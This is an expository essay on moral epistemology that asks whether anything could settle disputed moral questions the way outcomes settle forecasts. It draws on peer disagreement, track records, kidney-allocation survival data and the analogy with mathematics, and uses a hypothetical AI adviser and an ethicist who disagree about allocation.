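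McGrath asked for a current dispute in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman proposes the disputes over same-sex marriage and the equal treatment of women. He supports same-sex marriage and equal treatment, as do most people who have studied ethics extensively. But he can't simply claim that studying ethics gives his side an advantage, because, as McGrath has pointed out, the best moral training might instead be an upbringing among virtuous people who spend little time on arguments.

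Sherman therefore claims an advantage only if it meets three conditions. Most people with an opinion on the matter must agree that it is an advantage. Those who lack it would probably have to admit this if they thought about it. There must also be a plausible explanation for why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

One of Sherman's examples is being open to correction. Most people recognise that dogmatism makes their opponents less likely to see the truth. Sherman suspects that many people who oppose same-sex marriage are dogmatic themselves but haven't recognised this as a fault because they believe doubting their faith would be wrong. He makes similar claims about resistance to new moral ideas and about common reasoning errors, such as noticing only the evidence that fits one's existing view.

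This argument can hold even if most people on Sherman's own side don't reason well. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 400 support same-sex marriage and 600 oppose it. If 60 of the supporters and 20 of the opponents are open-minded, well informed and unbiased, then three-quarters of the town's best judges support it. But the result depends on who counts as open-minded, and if supporters decide that, they may exclude people for disagreeing with them. Nobody has done such a count, and Sherman admits that he has no hard evidence. He also admits that not noticing comparable faults in himself is only weak evidence that he has none.

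He proposes testing these explanations as hypotheses. For example, he wonders whether people oppose physician-assisted suicide because they are uncomfortable thinking about their own deaths. If so, people who have to confront death should be more likely to approve of the practice. A survey could test this prediction but would not show whose judgment was better. Dying patients may understand the question more clearly than others, or, like the slave traders, they may be biased because they have so much at stake.

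Still, if everyone's moral judgment were equally good, a large majority would be strong evidence for whatever it believed. Sherman points out that propaganda could then make a moral view more credible just by making it popular. These strange results give us good reason to think that some people's moral judgment is better than others', even if we can't always tell whose.

### An unanswered argument

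A person with a good argument that nobody has answered might also have an advantage. Cosker-Rowland illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door.

In 1990, the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote that the contestant in the Monty Hall problem should switch doors. Readers with doctorates in mathematics wrote to tell her she was wrong, but her answer was correct. The contestant's first choice is right only one time in three. Whenever it is wrong, the remaining door hides the car, so switching wins two times in three. The controversy died down only after about 1,000 school experiments confirmed her answer.

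Cosker-Rowland thinks vos Savant knew she was right even before the experiments, because her critics had not answered her argument and she could explain their mistake. They had ignored the effect of what the host knew. A philosopher working on a new question, such as the ethics of drone strikes, might occasionally be in the same position.

Careful argument may not settle moral disputes as well as it settles disputes about probability, for two reasons. When people disagree about a probability, at least one of them has probably reasoned badly, but Cosker-Rowland allows that people who reason equally well may reach different moral conclusions. Experiments and other checks have also shown that careful argument reliably answers questions about probability, but nobody has been able to measure how reliable it is on contested moral questions.

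### When both sides agree on the facts

Some disputes continue after people correct their factual mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, two people can agree that the death penalty doesn't deter crime but disagree about whether it is justified, because one thinks it is the fitting punishment for certain crimes. Bias might discredit the view of a prisoner who faces execution or a relative who wants revenge, but it can't discredit either position if each has calm, well-informed supporters with no personal stake.

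Sherman reaches this limit with John Finnis, a philosopher who opposes same-sex marriage. He claims only that people like Finnis are a small minority among careful thinkers, not that Finnis is dogmatic or biased. McGrath argues in her reply to King that even a single opponent undermines your claim to knowledge if you have no more reason to think that person is mistaken than that you are.

Sherman answers that being in a small minority is itself a reason to suspect error. McGrath made a similar point in 2008 about the few intelligent people who deny that there is an external world. This seems right, but it helps only where most careful people agree. If excluding everyone with an obvious fault leaves the rest evenly divided, removing bias has not identified the better judges.

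### Uncontested cases as a screening test

Some moral questions have answers that hardly anyone disputes. Kornblith notes in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?* that McGrath's later book starts from the view that we have a great deal of moral knowledge, including the knowledge that rape is wrong. We could use such cases to screen out moral advisers who get them wrong.

This test would exclude some terrible advisers but would not rank the others. Singer and Korsgaard would both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. A person can also pass by repeating what everyone else believes, which requires no special ability.

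Questions that people used to dispute are more informative, because some thinkers answered them before there was general agreement. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were well ahead of their time, Bentham in arguing that animals' suffering matters and Mill in supporting women's rights. Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether this record is evidence that utilitarians are right about current disputes, such as how much weight to give to future people. She agreed that it would count in their favour, but said one would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others.

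A fair comparison would also have to include positions that utilitarians took and later generations rejected. Even a good overall record might not carry over to new subjects. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Mill's judgment about women's rights may therefore be weak evidence that utilitarians are right about what we owe to people who don't exist yet.

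The record also has the answer-key problem, because it is scored against our present moral opinions, and some of those may be wrong. McGrath gives the example of killing a healthy patient so that his organs can save five others. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, but a utilitarian who disagreed could say that people once rejected Bentham's and Mill's views too. Pierson doubts that any utilitarian would go that far. Still, the record can't show whether the utilitarian's view would be moral insight or a serious mistake.

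McGrath has also suggested a more personal kind of track record. If you have often come to share a friend's moral views after further thought or experience, it may be reasonable to trust that friend where you still disagree. This kind of record can cover contested questions, but your friend may simply be persuasive, and someone with a different friend may have come to hold the opposite views.

Agreement among philosophers is open to a similar doubt. Sherman points out that most of them have gradually accepted the case Mary Wollstonecraft and Bentham made more than 200 years ago for treating women equally and accepting homosexuality. This is a good counterexample to the claim that moral philosophers never converge. But McGrath notes that the American public's views of same-sex couples changed rapidly in the 1990s, apparently because popular public figures came out as gay. If philosophers changed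 their minds for the same reason as everyone else, their agreement tells us little about whether studying ethics improves moral judgment.

### Do other fields also rely on unchecked judgment?

The philosophers Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that McGrath's standard would undermine scientific knowledge as well. Some pastors believe that the earth is no more than 10,000 years old and that God planted fossils to make it look older, so they don't accept the fossils as a check on who is right. If knowledge requires a check that neither side disputes, it seems to follow that biologists don't know the earth is millions of years old.

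Cosker-Rowland answers with another reason to side with the biologists. Their theory explains the same fossils without a supernatural being, and when theories are otherwise equal, we should prefer the one that needs fewer kinds of things. No independent check supports this principle either, but nearly everyone who has considered it accepts it. Its defenders include religious philosophers such as Thomas Aquinas, and Cosker-Rowland knows of no believer in a young earth who rejects it.

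The same objection applies to perception. Looking outside for rain is a good check on a weather forecaster, but it relies on the senses, which nobody can test without using them. If we can trust our senses without an outside check, perhaps we can trust our moral intuitions too.

McGrath's argument requires only that a check not be seriously controversial, not that a further check support it. Perception meets this condition. Weather forecasters with rival theories who stand in the same street will agree about whether it is raining, while Singer and Korsgaard can know all the same facts about a case and still disagree about what is right. A check can't settle a dispute if one side rejects it, though agreement doesn't guarantee truth.

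Some moral intuitions are widely shared. Nearly everyone thinks that a passer-by should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning toddler, even if it ruins a new suit. Singer, who invented the example, argues that people who accept this must also accept a duty to help distant strangers in desperate need. Many people agree about the pond but reject his conclusion. No later observation will settle that disagreement in the way that tomorrow's weather will settle a disagreement between forecasters about whether it will rain.

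## Which features of the other cases moral questions lack

Tomorrow's weather can settle a dispute between forecasters because it has several useful features. Moral questions lack only some of them. The table compares the fields on all seven features of an arbiter.

| | Independence | Advance agreement | Determinacy | Delay | Noise | Coverage | Question mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
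| Games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hours | High over a few games | Whole games, few single moves | Who won, not which moves were good |
| Formal proof | Yes | Nearly always | Yes, once a proof exists | Minutes, once a proof exists | None | Statements with a formal proof | Formal statement may not be the intended one |
| Protein structure | Mostly | Yes, in contests | Not where the protein moves | Up to years | Some measurement error | Proteins someone has measured | Shape in a crystal, not in a cell |
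| Weather | Yes for position, less for wind | Yes | Yes | Days | High for rare events | Good, but thin over oceans | Accuracy, not steadiness |
| World events | Usually | Yes, if the wording is clear | Usually | Weeks to decades | High | Questions with a checkable answer | A narrow event, not the broad issue |
| Cancer screening | Biopsy yes, panel no | Usually | Usually | Days to years | High, since cancer is rare | Poor for women nobody recalled | Whether there is cancer, not whether finding it helps |
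| Moral questions | None found for disputed questions | Sometimes | Disputed | No date to wait for | Unknown | Factual parts only | What happens, not how much it matters |

A feature is missing only in practice if better instruments, more records or more patience could supply it, and missing in principle if nothing could.

### Noise, delay, agreement and determinacy

Nobody has found an arbiter of disputed moral questions that we know to be better than chance. Even a poor one would let us compare advisers. Suppose an arbiter got yes-or-no moral questions right only 60 percent of the time, with random mistakes. An adviser who was right on 80 percent of the questions would agree with it 56 percent of the time, and one who was right on 70 percent would agree with it 54 percent of the time. We could tell the two advisers apart, though it would take thousands of questions.

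Delay is harder to deal with in moral questions because there is no set time to check the answer. A forecast about 2060 can be checked that year, but nobody can say what event would show whether young patients should get donated kidneys before old ones. Later generations may agree on an answer, but their agreement would be another moral judgment.

People in a moral dispute often have no advance agreement about how to settle it, but they could make one, and sometimes do. They can agree to hold a vote, ask a judge or toss a coin. But such an agreement may change the right answer, whereas forecasters' agreement to use a thermometer doesn't change the temperature. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) discusses an example from the philosopher John Taurek, in which the people of an island buy a boat together. A volcano later erupts with 80 of them at one end of the island and 20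 at the other, and the captain can rescue only one group. The islanders would have done well to agree beforehand that the captain should save the larger group, since each of them had an 80 percent chance of being in it. Taurek thinks that such an agreement gives the captain a reason to save the 80, but that without one the captain should toss a coin. The agreement therefore settles what the captain should do, but not what would have been right without it.

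People disagree about whether every moral question has one definite answer. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, compare saving one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, with saving three 70-year-olds, who might live another 10 each. Saving the 20-year-old gains twice as many years, but saving the others saves three times as many people. They say it is unclear which is better. That could be because the answer is hard to find or because there isn't one. A committee could get a definite verdict by defining the better choice as the one that gains more years, but anyone who would have saved the three older people would reject that definition.

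### What survival records can settle

Many moral disputes are partly about facts, and outcomes can settle that part. About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney at any time, and roughly a fifth of them receive one each year, according to MIT News' *How should we prioritize patients waiting for kidney transplants?* Suppose an AI system recommends giving each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life, while a hospital's ethicist recommends a lottery. If they disagree about how many years each rule would add, survival records can show who is right.

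Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2025), in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, made this comparison with data on patients who were on the US waiting list between 2000 and 2010, following their survival until February 2020. They estimated the years of life that a transplant adds for the average recipient:

| Rule | Years added |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 7.54 |
| The system in use | 9.29 |
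| Assignment that adds the most years | 14.08 |

These figures are estimates because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a transplant. Patients can also turn down a kidney and wait for a better one, so those who accept a particular kidney may differ from those who refuse it. The researchers had to model these choices to separate the effect of the transplant from the effect of differences between the patients. An AI system and a statistician could disagree about how to do this, but their dispute would be factual, and more data or a better experiment could help settle it.

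The study also found that healthier patients tend to gain more years from a transplant than the sickest patients do. This is partly because whatever made a patient so ill may also damage the new kidney. Anyone who wants to put the sickest first on the plausible but mistaken belief that this adds the most years should therefore change their mind, but the finding is no reason for someone to do so if they want to put the sickest first because they are the worst off.

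The records don't settle who should get a kidney. In an example with invented numbers, one kidney could go to either of two patients. The healthier patient would live 10 more years without it and 25 with it. The sicker one would live 2 more years without it and 7 with it.

| Rule | Healthier patient's expected years | Sicker patient's expected years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the patient who gains most | 25 | 2 | 27 |
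| Toss a coin | 17.5 | 4.5 | 22 |
| Give it to the sicker patient | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The AI system and the ethicist could accept every number here and still disagree. Tossing a coin loses five years of life on average compared with giving the kidney to the healthier patient, but that figure doesn't settle whether an equal chance is worth five years. A weighted lottery that gave the healthier patient a 75 percent chance would lose only two and a half years. Similar calculations give the loss for any other odds but don't determine which odds to choose.

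In the US study, the corresponding loss from a lottery is about six and a half years of life per transplant. Agarwal told MIT News that researchers like him can measure such trade-offs but are not necessarily the right people to make the ethical decision. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* puts the value of one more year per recipient at nearly $4 billion a year, but this assumes that a year of life is worth $300,000, which can't be tested against survival records.

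Philosophers also disagree when the facts are simple. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Taurek would toss the coin. Both know how many people would die in each case, so counting the dead afterwards would not settle their disagreement.

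Eidelson (2013) describes a real proposal that met the same kind of objection. A US transplant committee wanted to match the kidneys likely to last longest with the patients likely to live longest, which it estimated would add 8,380 years of life annually. Critics called this age discrimination because it would deliberately give the best kidneys to younger patients. They could make this objection even if the estimate was correct.

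Questions of fairness are also partly factual. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* discusses a 2018 change to the US rules for donor hearts, which was meant to help patients at high risk of dying while they waited, including those on temporary mechanical support. Hospitals differ in how much they use such support, so the change may have made access to hearts less equal between regions. Records can show whether it did. But the ethicist Robert Veatch would rank principles such as equal treatment above good consequences, and someone with the opposite ranking could reach a different verdict from the same records.

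Hospitals can't avoid the choice by relying on medical need alone. Persad and colleagues argue that no medical criterion for allocating scarce treatment is free of values. A doctor can measure how ill a patient is and how long the patient will probably live after a transplant, but can't measure which of these should count for more.

Coverage is therefore a practical problem for the factual parts of a moral dispute, since better records would cover more of them. For the other parts, the question mismatch is a problem of principle, because data on years of life support a conclusion about who should get the kidney only when combined with a premise about what matters. If the AI system and the ethicist both cared only about years of life, the survival data would settle their whole dispute. But they disagree about that premise, so more survival data won't help.

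### What there would be for an arbiter to report

Whether anything independent of both sides could settle the premise depends on what moral truths are, if there are any.

The philosopher David Enoch holds that moral truths are independent of us and are not facts about the natural world. Woods (2018) explains in *Mathematics, Morality, and Self-Effacement* that realists of this kind think moral facts are cut off from the causes that shape our beliefs about the physical world. This rules out measuring moral facts with an instrument. An aircraft's sensors can locate a hurricane because wind and pressure affect them, but a moral fact that causes nothing can't affect a sensor. On Enoch's view, there can be a right answer about the kidney, and one adviser may have found it, but there is no way to reach that answer without relying on someone's moral judgment.

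Enoch doesn't think that disagreement counts heavily against moral realism. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, summarises his argument. When two people disagree about arithmetic, we still assume that it has right answers and that at least one of them has made a mistake, and a moral realist can say the same about ethics. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that moral truths exist, but it doesn't help anyone find out who made the mistake. Two people who get different totals for a restaurant bill can add it up again to find the error, while the AI system and the ethicist can recheck their reasoning many times and still disagree.

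Other realists allow moral facts to have effects. Richard Boyd, for example, thinks that moral properties are clusters of ordinary natural properties. If he is right, an instrument could conceivably detect them, but people would first have to agree on which natural properties to measure. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment, which Clarke-Doane (2024) discusses in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*. People on Earth call actions "good" based on their consequences, while people on a twin planet use the word based on something else, such as whether the actions keep to certain duties. A perfect instrument could measure both properties, but people from the two planets would still seem to disagree about what is good.

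John Rawls, the best-known defender of a procedural view, held that there are no facts about justice apart from a suitable procedure for choosing principles. In his procedure, people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. If such a procedure makes a rule just, ethics could conceivably have verdicts that follow from agreed rules, as Go does.

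People dispute the procedure, however. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a similar one but assumed that the people choosing would think themselves equally likely to end up as anyone. They would give the kidney to the healthier of the two patients, because this gives the highest average, 13.5 years. Rawls rejected that use of probabilities and thought people would protect whoever ended up worst off. They would then give the kidney to the sicker patient, who would live 7 years instead of 2. Rawls meant his procedure for a society's basic institutions, not for hospital decisions, but the example shows that one detail of the procedure can change who gets the kidney. An AI system could carry out either version without error and still not show which version to use.

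Moral relativism, which Gilbert Harman defended, makes moral truth depend on something closer to an existing agreement. If what is right depends on a culture's standards, a careful study of the culture could settle disputes among its members, but it would help less with disputes between cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection, made famous by G. E. Moore, that two people from different cultures don't disagree if each is only making a true statement about their own culture. An arbiter could then rule that both are right without settling what to do with a kidney that both cultures wanted to allocate.

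J. L. Mackie held that there are no objective moral truths. If so, no objective fact about fairness can settle a dispute between an AI system and an ethicist. One of his arguments was that scientists disagree because they have to guess from too little evidence, and that moral disputes can't plausibly be explained that way.

The lack of an arbiter is only weak evidence for Mackie's view. Enoch's view also implies that no instrument will detect moral facts, and Rawls's implies that people won't reach an agreed verdict until they agree on a procedure. Someone who infers from persistent disagreement that there are no moral truths also has to rule out other explanations for the disagreement, such as bias and factual mistakes.

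### Mathematicians don't prove their axioms either

Most philosophers think numbers, like Enoch's moral facts, don't cause anything, so no instrument can measure them. Yet mathematicians regularly settle disputes about numbers, so the lack of a measuring instrument can't be the whole difference between moral questions and the other cases. The philosopher James Rachels thought the difference between mathematics and ethics was that mathematics has proofs and ethics doesn't.

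Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology: The Mathematics Analogy*, replies that a proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are. Moral arguments can take the same form. Someone could adopt the axiom that each kidney should go to the patient who would gain the most years from it, add the facts about the two patients, and deduce that the healthier one should get it. Lean could check the deduction, and the ethicist would accept the proof but still reject the axiom.

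Self-evidence does not always distinguish mathematical axioms from moral ones, because mathematicians accept some axioms mainly for what follows from them. According to the axiom of choice, we can pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if there are infinitely many sets and no rule for picking. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, point out that this axiom has both attractive and strange consequences. It implies that any two infinite sets are either the same size or one is larger than the other. It also implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a solid ball can be split into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians who accept the axiom have decided to give up the intuitions about volume that conflict with it.

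Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgments reflective equilibrium, and they use it in ethics too. The principle of doing the most good has the plausible implication that a lifeboat should rescue five people instead of one. But it also seems to allow killing a healthy patient for his organs, so most people reject or restrict the principle.

Mathematicians also disagree about axioms more than outsiders expect. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, and Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every whole number has a next one. Jonas describes a continuing dispute over the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it. Some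 set theorists are looking for a new axiom to settle the question, and others doubt that it has a single answer.

Disputes over axioms do little to disrupt the rest of mathematics because most mathematicians ask what follows from given axioms, not which axioms are true. A theorem can list the axiom of choice as an assumption, and someone who rejects the axiom can still agree that the Banach–Tarski paradox follows from it. Mathematicians who disagree about the continuum hypothesis also accept Gödel's and Cohen's results, which together show that the standard axioms cannot settle it.

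People in a moral dispute can agree on conditional claims too. An ethicist can grant that if years of life are all that matter, the healthier patient should get the kidney. But people rarely disagree about that conditional claim, and a surgeon can't transplant a kidney on the assumption that only years of life matter while leaving open whether that's true.

In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Justin Clarke-Doane argues that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral ones to be self-evident, provable or supported by observation. Anyone who denies that there are independent moral facts because we could not know them should therefore say the same about mathematics. But he limits the parallel, writing in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) that practical questions demand a single answer in a way that mathematical questions don't.

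Clarke-Doane's model, which he explains in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, is the parallel postulate of geometry. The postulate says that if two straight lines cross a third, and the angles they make with it on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will meet on that side. This is true in Euclidean geometry and false in hyperbolic geometry. There is one answer to whether it is true of physical space, but in pure mathematics each geometry correctly describes its own kind of line. Clarke-Doane thinks that the axiom of choice is similar, and that there are sets for which it holds and others for which it fails. He makes an exception for arithmetic, so in his view the number of primes below a trillion is not a matter of choice.

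The same approach doesn't work for the kidney. Even if there were two equally good concepts of fairness, one favouring the lottery and the other the healthier patient, the hospital would still have to give the kidney to someone. Jonas uses this contrast against moral realists who take comfort from disputes in mathematics. Two set theorists who seem to disagree may both be right about different sets, so their dispute doesn't threaten the view that sets exist. A moral realist who explained away the kidney dispute in the same way would have to give up the idea that one side is right about what to do.

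Clarke-Doane concludes, more radically, that even moral facts would not settle what to do. Suppose it is a fact that a surgeon ought to give a kidney to the healthier of two patients. We can define a rival notion, ought*, which people could use for praise and blame in the same way but which favours the sicker patient. Even if the surgeon knows what she ought to do and what she ought* to do, she still has to decide which to act on. If Clarke-Doane is right, an arbiter that reported every moral fact would still leave that decision open.

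McGrath objects that some facts clearly do settle questions of this kind, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. In his replies, Clarke-Doane denies even this, because a person still has to move from the fact to the expectation. McGrath's example is convincing for forecasts, because someone who knows a storm will hit Florida has no serious question left about whether to expect it there. But it doesn't show that moral facts would work the same way. McGrath also suggests that there may be no rival notions like ought*. *The Normative Pluriverse* argues that Clarke-Doane presents his challenge to realism badly, and offers an improved version.

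Woods rejects the earlier part of Clarke-Doane's argument, that moral and mathematical beliefs are equally well supported. A sceptic might argue that evolution and upbringing explain our moral beliefs whether or not they are true. To show that this is the best explanation, the sceptic has to compare it with others, which takes logic and some mathematics but no moral beliefs. A similar argument against mathematics would undermine itself by casting doubt on the tools it uses. Woods concludes that moral beliefs need some further justification that mathematical beliefs don't. Even if Woods is right, this doesn't help the hospital decide which moral belief to give up, because the sceptic's argument applies equally to the belief that only years matter and the belief that everyone deserves an equal chance.
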